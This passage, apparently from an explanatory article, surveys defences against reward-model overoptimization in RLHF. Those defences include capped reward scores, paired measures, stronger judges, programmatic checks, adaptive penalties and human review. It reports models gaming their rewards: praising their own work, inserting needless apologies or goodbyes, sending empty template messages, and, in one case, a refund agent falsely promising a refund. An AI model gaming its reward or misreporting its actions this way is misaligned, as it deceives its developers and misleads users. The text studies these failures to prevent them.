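In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead set a maximum for each reward model's score. They assume that each reward model is a useful guide up to a certain score, after which higher scores go with worse replies. During training, the weight given to each reward changes so that its score rises to the limit but not past it. For example, once the politeness score reaches its limit, the agent gains nothing from another apology. Moskovitz and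 colleagues report that this improved performance in their evaluations.

The limits are hard to find. To find them, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method, first trains agents to maximize the reward model with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. It then compares the agents' scores from the reward model with their scores from a gold model. This requires a measure more trustworthy than the reward model, and if such a measure were practical to use throughout training, it would make a better reward. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the limits depend on how the component scores are correlated, so a limit for politeness may be wrong once the developer adds a reward for empathy. Moskovitz and colleagues propose a way to search for the limits during a single training run.

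### Measures in pairs

Another defence is to pair two measures so that gaming one lowers the other. At each step of its games, *CollabBench* gives the agent one point for sending a message and up to one more for the quality of the step, which a model judge scores on helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy. Empty chatter is meant to earn only the first point.

The formula doesn't quite achieve this, because it adds the two scores. A useless message can earn 1 + 0 = 1, the same as a perfect step without a message (0 + 1). The main deterrent to chatter is the agent's separate efficiency reward, which falls as messages take up steps.

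The 15 people in the study rated the agent trained with all the rewards much higher for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy than the one trained on efficiency alone. Both agents finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained model. But the efficiency-only agent lacked both the message point and the quality score, so the comparison doesn't show that pairing them prevents gaming. *CollabBench* treats gaming as an open problem and notes that models can still fall back on template-like messages with little content.

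*SOPO* averages the student's scores over all turns, so a deliberately empty first answer lowers the average. Two answers that score 0.6 and 0.7 have the same average as a single answer that scores 0.65, so the method also favours shorter attempts. For a support agent, the average would discourage a careless first reply, and the preference for shorter attempts would discourage needless extra turns. That preference might also discourage useful questions, as turn penalties do.

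### Stronger judges and moving penalties

Gandhi and colleagues found that their model's tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge, than on the small judge used in training. They hadn't trained the model against Claude because that was too expensive. Tricks learned against one judge would probably work less well on any other, so the test doesn't show how easily a model could learn to fool Claude if trained against it.

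A developer can also use the judge for only part of the reward. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to raise its judge's score by praising its own work. As one of three remedies, the researchers based a fraction of the reward on a program that checked whether the answer was correct, which self-praise can't affect. For the refund agent, a program might check whether every action the agent claims to have taken appears in the record of tool calls. That would catch the false promise in late-delivery conversation D (warm, no refund), but there is no such check for courtesy.

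Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model and add penalties as faults appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

R = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

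In the counselling experiment, the method raised the final MindEval score from 3.37 to 3.80. The best score during training also rose, from 3.69 to 3.92, so the method did better than stopping ordinary training at its best point. The number of faults per reply fell from more than four to fewer than two. The method also worked in the conversations with a simulated patient and with the retrained reward model.

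The method can only react to habits that have already appeared. Replies that began with "Okay" returned to their earlier frequency until a penalty explicitly covered them. The method also works best on faults that a reader can recognize from the transcripts. The model that writes the penalties would miss a comforting falsehood unless it had the relevant facts.

### Checks by people

In several of these cases, people found a problem that the automatic scores had not shown. Han and colleagues discovered the needless goodbyes by reading replies, and Gandhi and colleagues' two annotators rejected the lines that the judge had scored highly. OpenAI's expert testers at least sensed that something was wrong.

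Human evaluation can expose gaming only if people judge something the reward did not already measure. Meta's test with real users could reliably show whether the chatbot earned more hearts, but not whether it had become more useful. Using hearts to measure usefulness would be circular, like testing an agent with the judge that trained it. Gandhi and colleagues instead asked annotators which of two lines was more natural and appropriate.

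A developer could catch harm that shows up only later by contacting customers a week after the conversation, or by rewarding the agent when they come back. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals they would like to explore, but warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model because they may have little connection with any particular reply. A customer may leave because of one false promise, or because a cheaper delivery company has opened nearby.
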